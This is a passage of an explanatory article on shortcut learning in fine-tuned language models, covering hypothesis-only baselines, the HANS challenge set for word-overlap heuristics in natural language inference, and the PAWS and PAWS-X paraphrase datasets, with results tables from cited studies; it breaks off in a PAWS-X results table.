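# Shortcut learning in fine-tuned language models: testing for it and training against it

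## What a shortcut is and why ordinary test accuracy misses it

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model bases its answers on a feature that merely tends to accompany the right answer. A language model that has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing might go by how many words they share. This works on most pairs, so the model scores well on any test that resembles the training data, and the problem can stay hidden until the model is given pairs for which word overlap leads to the wrong answer.

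Fine-tuned language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict words in a large body of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, a developer trains it further on a smaller set of examples for one task, each with its correct label. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) set new records on eleven language tasks by fine-tuning their pretrained network, also called BERT, with only one added output layer. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to lower its loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Standard fine-tuning, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training set and includes no measure against shortcuts.

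The developer sets aside some of the labelled examples before training, then counts how many of them the trained model gets right. This measure is called in-distribution accuracy because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training data.

### Two tasks and two training sets

Much of the research on shortcuts in language concerns natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. A premise entails a hypothesis if someone who accepts the premise would take the hypothesis to be true. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it may or may not be true.

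The example comes from the instructions for SNLI, the Stanford NLI corpus. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed about 2,500 crowd workers photo captions without the photos. They asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 sentence pairs, roughly a hundred times more than any comparable resource. For *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres of American English, including fiction, telephone conversations and travel guides. Their corpus, MNLI (also MultiNLI), has 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. The training pairs come from only five of the genres, which are also the ones in the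 "matched" test set. The "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) gives the pair "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which share every word but are not paraphrases.

### The definition

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a shortcut, a decision rule that works on most examples like the training data but does not solve the task as people intended. In the paper's toy example, a small network is trained to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the stars are at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new images of the same kind but falls to random guessing when the shapes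 swap places, because it learned their positions. Shape separates the two classes in the training images, but so do position and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. All three rules pass a held-out test set from the same collection, so accuracy on that set doesn't show which one the network learned.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set can reveal a shortcut that ordinary test accuracy misses. It comes from a different source than the training data or is built differently, for example with stars and moons in random positions or at random sizes. People still have to decide which rule is the intended one, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge.

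The term "shortcut" still has no single formal definition. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) identifies three in use. A shortcut can be defined as a feature that gives high accuracy in distribution but fails when the distribution shifts, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, or a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. The first definition is the most practical for testing a fine-tuned model, because it requires only labelled examples and the model's answers.

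### Ninety-five in a hundred

Suppose a cue gives the right label on 95 of every 100 examples in a dataset with two labels. A model that follows only the cue scores 95% on the training set. It also scores 95% on a random held-out portion, or any other test set, with the same proportion of exceptions to the cue. On a test set made only of exceptions, it scores 0%. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection in which text length was the cue, likewise notes that the shortcut is equally present in both parts of the usual split into 80% training and 20% test data.

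One might hope that training would take care of the exceptions, since the loss does count them as errors. The pressure is weaker than it looks. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, each example contributes −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A model that answers fifty-fifty every time has an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that puts 95% on whichever label the cue indicates has an average loss of

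0.95 × (−ln 0.95) + 0.05 × (−ln 0.05) ≈ 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20.

So the cue alone removes about 70% of the loss. A model could remove the remaining 0.20 by learning the intended rule, but it could lower the training loss just as far by keeping the cue and memorising the exceptions one by one.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates shortcut learning in a very simple model. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples, each a list of 300 numbers. One number was the correct label. Another was a cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time, on a scale ten times larger, and the other 298 were random noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training, with a loss of around one billionth, but scored under 40% on a test set where the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the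 noise to fit individually the training examples where the cue was wrong, which doesn't help on new examples. They argue that gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss tends towards the smallest weights that separate the training examples with a fixed margin, and a cue on a large scale needs only a small weight.

Whether a model relies on a cue therefore depends on how easily it can extract the cue as well as how often the cue is right. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied the two separately in synthetic data and found that networks can prefer an easy feature to a more reliable one. In their experiments linear models were relatively free of this bias, and one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. This is a little at odds with Puli and colleagues' result for linear models. The likely reason is that the inputs of Hermann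 and colleagues contained no spare noise for memorising exceptions, but the exact conditions under which models prefer a shortcut are not settled. Both results also come from small artificial problems. The evidence for language models is more indirect. *Learning Shortcuts*, a short survey by Bihani and Rayz (2024), reports findings that models pick up shortcuts mainly in the early iterations of training, when focusing on the most frequent words reduces the loss fastest.

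### Hypothesis-only baselines

The early evidence of shortcuts in NLI came from classifiers that see only the hypothesis, now known as hypothesis-only baselines. Without the premise, a classifier can't tell whether the hypothesis follows from it, so it should do about as well as one that always predicts the most common label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used an off-the-shelf text classifier that looks at single words and adjacent pairs of words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a neural sentence encoder. The table gives accuracies in per cent; the MNLI figures from Poliak and colleagues are for the development sets.

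| Dataset | Most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Poliak and colleagues tested their classifier on ten datasets in all. On six, it did better than always guessing the most common label, and on one of those six it also beat the best published result from systems that used the premises.

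The cues come from how people write hypotheses when they have to work quickly. Gururangan and colleagues found that workers changed dogs to "animals" to write an entailment, added a purpose or a reason to write a neutral sentence, and used "nobody" or "never" to write a contradiction. "Sleeping" is a good sign of contradiction in SNLI because it contradicts nearly any activity in a photo. Length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailments have seven or fewer. Some of this may come from the instructions, whose example of an entailment contains both "animals" and "outdoors".

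The premises in the table's mismatched row come from genres absent from the training data, so the mismatched set is OOD by definition. The hypothesis-only classifiers still lose almost no accuracy on it, because its hypotheses were produced in the same way as those in the training data and contain the same cues. A good score on an OOD set is therefore weak evidence against a shortcut unless the shortcut's cue no longer predicts the label in that set.

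The problem occurs in data written by language models as well as by crowd workers. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI and tested them on model-written NLI data. A BERT classifier scored 72% on SNLI's own hypotheses and 88% on GPT-4's.

### A cue in the data and a cue in the model

The success of a hypothesis-only baseline shows that the dataset contains a usable cue. It does not show that an NLI model with access to both sentences uses that cue or ignores the premise, because the baseline is a separate model, trained without the premise and left with only cues to learn from.

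Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into the examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They interpreted this large drop as heavy reliance on the cues. But examples without give-away words may also be harder for other reasons, and a model that only copied the hypothesis-only classifier's answers would have scored 0% on the hard part.

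A more direct test is to keep the cue and change the right answer. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took SNLI examples that a cue-based model had answered correctly and rewrote 300 premises by hand so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on ordinary SNLI data, and it gave the new label in about 73% of cases, so it was using the premise at least much of the time. But accuracy was only 42% where the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. They call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", which seems accurate.

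Other models do much worse on similar tests. In The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (2019), Benjamin Heinzerling describes a fine-tuned BERT that scored 77% at picking the assumption that makes an argument valid, where guessing gives 50%. Words like "not" predicted the answer, and the model's accuracy dropped to chance on a version of the dataset where they no longer did. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) randomly swapped premises in ten datasets, not all of them NLI, and counted how often the prediction changed as it should. They found that reliance on partial input depends mainly on the data, so a result on one dataset does not carry over to another.

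A weak partial-input baseline does not rule out shortcuts either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that such a baseline can coexist with trivial patterns that are visible only in the full input. Word overlap is an obvious candidate, since measuring it requires both sentences. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset on Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% of random guessing, and takes them as evidence that the data are robust against simple artifacts. Those scores are reassuring about cues within the hypothesis, but they do not measure word overlap.

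The distinction still matters for larger models. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, found that simple word counts predict the answers in several of nineteen benchmarks for large language models. Some of the models did better on the questions whose answers the counts predicted, but Pacchiardi and colleagues call their evidence that the models rely on such cues inconclusive. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, still treat shortcuts as a problem for large language models.

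One can test whether a model uses a cue with attribution or a challenge set. Attribution estimates how much each input word contributed to a prediction. A challenge set is an OOD set with a known part on which a model using a named shortcut must fail. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a challenge set for word overlap and related heuristics in NLI. PAWS and its multilingual counterpart PAWS-X do the same for paraphrase. Anyone relying on these sets needs to know what their scores measure and whether any training method improves those scores more than it improves in-distribution accuracy. In the example above, a method that memorises a few more of the five exceptions, or labels the other 95 with more confidence, lowers the training loss but leaves the model relying on the shortcut as much as before.

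## Testing for word-overlap heuristics with HANS

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a set of 30,000 English sentence pairs for testing whether an NLI model relies on word overlap. In every pair, all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words match will therefore get that half right and the other half wrong.

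### Three heuristics

McCoy and colleagues built HANS around three rules that a model could follow without understanding the sentences. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words, in any order. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails any unbroken run of its words. Under the constituent heuristic, it entails any complete phrase or clause within it, meaning any unit with its own branch in the parse tree. For each rule, the table gives a pair on which the rule fails and the number of MNLI training pairs that support and contradict it.

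| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | MNLI pairs for | MNLI pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

Every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap, so the 2,158 pairs in the first row include those in the rows below. The lexical overlap rule gives the right answer for 89% of the pairs it applies to, and the subsequence and constituent rules each do so for 95%.

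The 261 contradicting pairs are under 0.1% of MNLI's training pairs, and they are weaker evidence against the overlap rule than they seem. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn a second shortcut for these, answering "contradiction" if only the premise is negated, and keep the overlap rule for everything else. A few pairs are harder to handle with such a shortcut, such as the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

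McCoy and colleagues expect the same shortage in any crowdsourced NLI dataset. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* that workers may have reused the premise's words because that takes the least effort when writing an entailed sentence.

### Templates and controls

McCoy and colleagues generated the pairs from templates, which are sentence frames with slots for nouns, verbs and other words. One frame reads "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]". Filling it gives "The lawyer by the actor ran", which does not entail "The actor ran". Each heuristic has five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. With 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates, this makes 10,000 pairs per heuristic. (Some of the 30 come in several versions, for instance with a relative clause on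 the subject or on the object, so the literature also calls them subcases.)

The three heuristics in HANS are nested, but the pairs for a broader heuristic never fall under a narrower one, so researchers can score each heuristic separately. A hypothesis in the lexical overlap set is never an unbroken run of words from the premise, and one in the subsequence set is never a constituent of the premise.

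Two further controls rule out other explanations for a model's answer. The first controls for plausibility. A model could reject "The book read the student" without comparing it to the premise, simply because books don't read. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose a vocabulary in which nearly any noun is a plausible subject or object for any verb, so many HANS sentences describe lawyers, actors and senators seeing, helping or advising one another.

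The second control concerns verb frames, the grammatical patterns in which a verb can occur. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can learn this only if its training data includes "believe" followed by a clause. For such templates, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each relevant frame, so that a model trained on MNLI would have a chance to learn those frames.

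### Scoring

A model fine-tuned on MNLI chooses among three labels, but HANS has only two, because it is often unclear whether a HANS pair is neutral or a contradiction. For example, if the actor was helped by the judge, the actor may also have helped the judge, though the wording suggests otherwise. The tester takes the model's highest-scoring label and counts both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues also tried adding the two probabilities together and merging the two labels before training, but neither made much difference. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) applies the same conversion to Llama-2-7B.

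Mistakes are easy to make when converting a model's three labels to the dataset's two. In the Hugging Face version of HANS (*Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems*), 0 means entailment and 1 means non-entailment. A three-label model can also predict 2, and a script that compares the raw numbers will count every 2 as an error.

Three heuristics and two correct labels give six cells of 5,000 pairs each, and a useful report has an accuracy for all six. The overall figure can mislead badly. Suppose a model gets 98% of the entailment half right and 6% of the non-entailment half:

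(0.98 × 15,000 + 0.06 × 15,000) / 30,000 = (14,700 + 900) / 30,000 = 52%.

The model answers "entailment" on 14,700 + 14,100 = 28,800 pairs, or 96% of the set, so it is applying a rule very consistently, even though its overall score of 52% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model that chose between the two answers at random would score close to 50% on each half. A model that guessed evenly among the three MNLI labels would also average 50%, but it would score about 33% on the entailment half and 67% on the other, which is the opposite pattern. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) note in *Generalization in NLI* that random answers lean towards non-entailment.

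Accuracy on the non-entailment half is thus the main number to look at, but it isn't enough on its own, because a model that always answered "non-entailment" would score 100%. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) therefore also reports the lowest score among the six cells. In *UNMASK* (2026), LEACE, a method that erases a feature from a model's internal representations, raised BERT's non-entailment scores but cut its accuracy on the entailment half to 72%. Every other method in that comparison kept entailment accuracy above 97%.

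### The results in 2019

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words between the two sentences and has no information about word order. ESIM reads each sentence as a sequence, and SPINN combines phrases according to a parse tree that it receives with the sentence. BERT is the only one of the four with pretraining. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

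| Model | MNLI test set | Entailment: lexical | Entailment: subsequence | Entailment: constituent | Non-entailment: lexical | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models behaved as the heuristics predict. DA has no access to word order, so it could not distinguish sentences that differ only in that respect. ESIM did no better, even though it has access to word order.

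BERT's 16% on lexical overlap is an average over subcases with very different scores. It scored 39% on conjunctions, where the premise might be "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0% on passives and on subject-object swaps, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

The constituent cases were just as uneven. For premises like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT correctly rejected hypotheses like "The doctor resigned" 49% of the time but never rejected ones like "The lawyer danced", although the premise entails neither. A model that understood "if" should reject both. Partial success in a cell can therefore come from a narrower heuristic, so it is worth checking the 30 subcases before attributing an improvement to a better grasp of syntax.

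These results are old, and larger models have since done considerably better, but BERT with standard fine-tuning still fails in recent work. *UNMASK* reports accuracies of 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on its three non-entailment cells, averaged over three seeds, and 52.4% overall, which almost exactly matches the worked example above. The 9.5% figure has a standard deviation of 9.8 points. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) studies this variation between runs.

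### How people do

To check whether the sentences are simply hard, McCoy and colleagues collected judgements from 95 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and from three linguists who had not heard of the project. The workers averaged 76% and the linguists 97%. In an earlier study, workers from the same site had scored 92% on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people than the data the models learned from.

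The pattern of errors counts against the objection. The workers scored 75% where the right answer was entailment and 77% where it was not. If they had been following word overlap, the first figure would have been much higher than the second, as it was for every model. BERT, for example, averages about 97% on the entailment half and 12% on the other. Difficulty alone would explain low scores on both halves, but not such a large gap between them.

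The 76% figure for humans comes from fairly attentive readers, because McCoy and colleagues discarded another 105 workers for missing at least one of ten easy control questions. A balanced total can also hide uneven results across subcases. People do misread some of the subsequence constructions. In an older psycholinguistic experiment that the paper cites, participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then answered that Jerry had played the violin.

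### Training data or architecture?

The models might fail because MNLI provides too little training signal for learning to use syntax, or because their architecture cannot use it. McCoy and colleagues think both are possible but consider the data the more likely cause.

Their main evidence is BERT's 0% accuracy on subject-object swaps. Yoav Goldberg had found that the same pretrained BERT does well at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Fine-tuning on a corpus as small as MNLI seems unlikely to have removed that ability, so BERT could probably still tell subjects from objects but had learned nothing from MNLI about how the distinction affects entailment. The models also did very well once McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to the training data, except for DA on some subcases.

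SPINN beat DA and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent cases after all three were trained on MNLI, so MNLI must contain some usable evidence against the heuristics, and a tree-based architecture helps a model use it. The gain is small, though, since SPINN's highest accuracy on any category of non-entailment cases is 11%.

Later experiments have tested the argument by changing one factor at a time. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, evaluated BERT on HANS before any fine-tuning. They placed a blank between the premise and hypothesis and used "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the three labels. BERT scored 57.5% on the entailment half and 53.1% on the non-entailment half. After fine-tuning on 32 samples, it scored 98.3% and 3.3%, and after fine-tuning on 512, it scored 100% and 0.1%.

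The balance before fine-tuning is weak evidence by itself, because BERT scored only 42% on MNLI at that point, and a model that is mostly guessing has no consistent bias. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large scored 62.6% on HANS in the same fill-in-the-blank format, clearly above chance. After fine-tuning on 512 examples per label, its MNLI accuracy had risen from 51.1% to 84.3%, but its HANS accuracy had fallen to 54.8%. Its median accuracy on the non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap dropped below 10%. Together, the two results suggest that the models acquire the heuristic quickly during fine-tuning rather than from pretraining.

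If the data is at fault, then making the data worse should make the models worse. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, sorted MNLI's non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed them from the top down. With 6.4% removed, most pretrained models fell to about chance on HANS. Removing equally many pairs at random did no such damage. The few counterexamples in MNLI were evidently doing a lot of work. (Tu and colleagues count 727 non-entailment pairs with full overlap, against 261 in the original paper. The two teams probably matched words differently.)

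Changing the architecture has achieved much less. Bhargava and colleagues tried a Siamese network, which encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately, hoping to force the model to learn more abstract patterns. With BERT-base, it scored 51.3% on HANS, compared with 69% for standard fine-tuning with the same training code. Adapters, small trainable layers inserted into an otherwise frozen network, also did worse than standard fine-tuning. In *Improving Natural Language Inference with a Pretrained Parser* (2019), giving four models the representations of a syntactic parser improved overall HANS accuracy by only 1% to 3% but spread the errors more evenly over the two labels.

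The argument holds up fairly well, but it covers only data and architecture and leaves out pretraining. McCoy and colleagues could not rule out that BERT outperformed the other three models because it had seen more text. Tu and colleagues trained a BERT on MNLI from random initial weights, and it scored 49.9% on HANS. The pretrained BERT, with the same architecture and MNLI data, scored 62.5%. Pretraining doesn't remove the heuristic, but it lets a model learn more from the rare training pairs that contradict the heuristic.

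Min and colleagues distinguish a "missed connection", where BERT has the syntactic information but has not learned to use it for inference, from "representational inadequacy", where BERT lacks the information. After they augmented MNLI with about 400 pairs in which subject and object were swapped, accuracy also rose on constructions absent from those pairs, such as relative clauses. This fits a missed connection. Accuracy on passives hardly improved, even with three times as many added pairs, so BERT may lack the syntactic information for that construction.

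### What HANS leaves out

All HANS sentences come from a small set of templates rather than natural text. Tu and colleagues measured their average length at about nine words. Models trained directly on HANS examples soon reached 100% accuracy, so the patterns are easy to learn from examples.

A low HANS score can have causes other than reliance on overlap. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that some cues are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review. A tester can replace the name and check that the model's answer stays the same. But replacing a shared word usually changes the right answer too, because word overlap is, in their terms, necessary for the label but not sufficient. The tester therefore has to keep the overlap and change something else, and the model may fail because of that other change. For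 example, HANS uses passives and words like "probably", which are rare in MNLI.

Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. On non-entailment pairs, BERT-base scored 12.9% on HANS and 82.5% on the MNLI pairs, while RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% and 93.6%. They conclude that HANS may exaggerate how much models rely on word overlap.

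Another result suggests that much of this gap comes from the 80% threshold. Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and sorted the human-written pairs of SNLI into bins by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent for some of these bins.

| Hypothesis words found in the premise | Entailment pairs | Non-entailment pairs |
|---|---|---|
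| All | 99.7 | 13.3 |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 |
| 40% to just under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 |
| Above 0% but under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 |

With full overlap, BERT fails on natural sentences about as badly as on HANS. If the hypothesis contains even one new word, BERT often answers correctly, presumably because that word tends to create the contradiction, as when "two men" becomes "two women". Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI's labels are noisy, especially in small groups like this one, so the 13.3% is approximate. Still, the failure HANS measures seems to occur outside its templates too, though in a much narrower set of cases than "high word overlap" suggests.

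The lower rows show the reverse bias. When the sentences share few words, BERT tends to predict non-entailment and misses nearly half of the true entailments. HANS cannot detect this bias because all its pairs have full overlap.

A good score also doesn't prove that a model has stopped using the heuristic. Bhargava and colleagues took MNLI pairs on which fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa had low confidence and inserted random characters into 30% of the content words. Accuracy rose by 18 and 12 points on entailment pairs and fell by 29 and 8 points on contradictions. The researchers suggest that the models default to "entailment" when they can't recognise anything subtler, although the inserted characters had reduced the word overlap.

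HANS is also limited to English. *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) introduces a Chinese counterpart with lexical overlap and subsequence pairs. The multilingual model XLM-R, fine-tuned only on English NLI data, scored 100% on its entailment pairs and 57.8% on the rest. Adding Chinese NLI data raised the score on the rest to 70.6%. The bias evidently carries over to another language, but a score on one set is weak evidence of the size of the bias on the other, since the sentences differ.

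HANS tests only for word-overlap heuristics, so a model could do well on it and still treat "nobody" in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction. *Peel, Don't Whack* combines HANS with the Shortcut Suite, which has 3,000 pairs for each of six shortcuts: the three overlap heuristics, negation, position and a biblical style of writing.

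## Testing paraphrase judgements across languages with PAWS and PAWS-X

PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) is a collection of 108,463 English sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning. Researchers use it to test paraphrase models for the lexical overlap heuristic, much as they use HANS for NLI models. Its sentences come from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Quora, so they are more varied than the HANS templates. PAWS-X contains part of PAWS in six other languages. A score on either set is evidence about the shortcut only if the model was not trained on PAWS pairs, and most of the PAWS-X scores below come from models that were trained on them.

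### Swapped words and round-trip translations

Zhang and colleagues wanted to fill a gap in Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a corpus of about 400,000 pairs of real questions. Only about 1,000 pairs have two questions with exactly the same words, and 80% of those pairs are paraphrases. QQP therefore has very few training pairs in which a new word order changes the meaning.

They made such pairs by swapping words. A program labels each word's part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organisations. It then refills each position with a word or phrase of the same type from the same sentence, while a language model scores the candidates. The program keeps the best new sentence if it is nearly as probable as the original (a log-likelihood at most 3.0 lower). For example, "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?" About 3% of the candidates passed.

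Swapping words usually changes the meaning, so Zhang and colleagues needed another source of paraphrases with high word overlap. They translated sentences into German and back, taking the five best translations in each direction, and kept results whose word counts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original's. One such pair is "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" and "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia".

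They also wanted some reordering, so they matched the words that the two sentences share and calculated the inversion rate, which is the fraction of pairs of matches that cross. For example, six matched words give 15 pairs of matches, so nine crossings give a rate of 9/15 = 0.6. At least half of the sampled sentence pairs had a rate above 0.02.

Annotators corrected or rejected swapped sentences that read badly, and five raters then judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues kept the pairs on which at least four raters agreed. One excluded pair consisted of a question about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries swapped. Only three of the five raters said the two questions differ in meaning.

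Of the swapped pairs, 67% from Quora and 88% from Wikipedia were not paraphrases, while 95% of the back-translated pairs were paraphrases. A model could therefore have predicted most labels from the type of edit alone. To balance the labels, Zhang and colleagues also paired swapped sentences with back-translations of the same original, which combines both types of edit in one pair. They did this only for Wikipedia because their translation models handled Quora questions poorly.

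The two resulting datasets are PAWS-QQP, with 12,665 pairs (31.3% paraphrases), and PAWS-Wiki, with 65,401 pairs (44.2% paraphrases). Another 30,397 swapped pairs from Wikipedia serve as extra training data.

### Models trained on Quora questions

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on QQP, with and without the 11,988 training pairs of PAWS-QQP, and tested them on the remaining 677 PAWS-QQP pairs. The bag-of-words model uses only single words and adjacent word pairs, the BiLSTM processes each sentence in both directions, and DIIN is a convolutional network that compares the two sentences word by word. The table gives accuracy in per cent and, in the last two columns, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), which depends only on how well a model ranks paraphrases above other pairs.

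| Model | QQP accuracy | PAWS-QQP accuracy, trained on QQP | PAWS-QQP accuracy, PAWS pairs added | PAWS-QQP AUC, trained on QQP | PAWS-QQP AUC, PAWS pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 27.1 | 27.3 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 | 37.9 | 52.3 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 | 26.9 | 48.1 |
| DA | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 | 26.3 | 51.1 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 | 32.4 | 77.8 |
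| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 | 35.1 | 83.1 |

A model that labelled every pair a paraphrase would score about 31% on PAWS-QQP. BERT trained on QQP scored 33.5%, so it was labelling nearly every pair a paraphrase. After training that included PAWS pairs, it scored 85.0%, and its accuracy on ordinary QQP pairs stayed at 90.5%.

After the extra training, ESIM and DA were still slightly less accurate than a model that always answered "not a paraphrase", which would score about 69%. Their accuracy gains therefore don't show that they learned to distinguish the pairs. Their AUC suggests that they learned something, since it rose to around 50%, while random ranking would give about 31%. The bag-of-words model learned nothing, as one would expect if single words carry no information about the label.

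PAWS training data also helps on sentences from another source, though less. DIIN trained on QQP alone had an AUC of 46.0% on PAWS-Wiki, where random ranking gives about 44%. Adding PAWS-QQP pairs raised it to 70.5%, and adding PAWS-Wiki pairs instead raised it to 92.9%. Part of the difference may be because PAWS-Wiki has four times as many training pairs.

Zhang and colleagues made 656,000 further pairs and labelled them automatically by the method that produced them, with swapped pairs as non-paraphrases and back-translated pairs as paraphrases. Training on these noisy pairs before the human-labelled ones raised DIIN's accuracy on PAWS-Wiki from 88.6% to 91.8% and BERT's from 90.4% to 91.9%.

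### PAWS-X and its training regimes

For *PAWS-X* (2019), Yang, Zhang and colleagues took 4,000 random pairs from the development set of PAWS-Wiki. Professional translators put them into French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Without the sentences that were too garbled to translate, such as "It said that Easipower was", this produced 23,659 pairs, or just under 2,000 development and 2,000 test pairs per language. A machine translation system converted the 49,401 English training pairs into each language, giving 296,406 pairs. All translations keep the labels of the English originals.

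Google Research's *Releasing PAWS and PAWS-X* lists 79,798 training pairs for PAWS-Wiki, but this count includes the extra swapped pairs, which have no translations. Hugging Face's *PAWS-X* page notes that the same first sentence can occur in both the PAWS-X development and test sets, since both come from the PAWS-Wiki development set. Anyone who uses the original PAWS-Wiki development set to select a model is therefore selecting it partly on the English versions of the PAWS-X test pairs.

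Yang and colleagues compared four ways of training and testing multilingual BERT, a version of BERT pretrained on 104 languages:

- In zero-shot transfer, the model trains on English PAWS pairs and takes the test in another language. The score shows how far the ability learned in English carries over.
- In translate-train, it trains on machine-translated pairs in the test language. The score also depends on the quality of those translations.
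- In translate-test, it trains on English pairs, and a machine translates the test into English. A translation error can change the right answer before the model receives the pair.
- In merged training, it trains on the English pairs and all six translations together. This adds languages but no new pairs.

The table gives their accuracies in per cent.

| Regime | French | Spanish | German | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Average |
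|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 85.2 | 86.0 | 82.2 | 75.8 | 70.5 | 71.7 | 78.6 |
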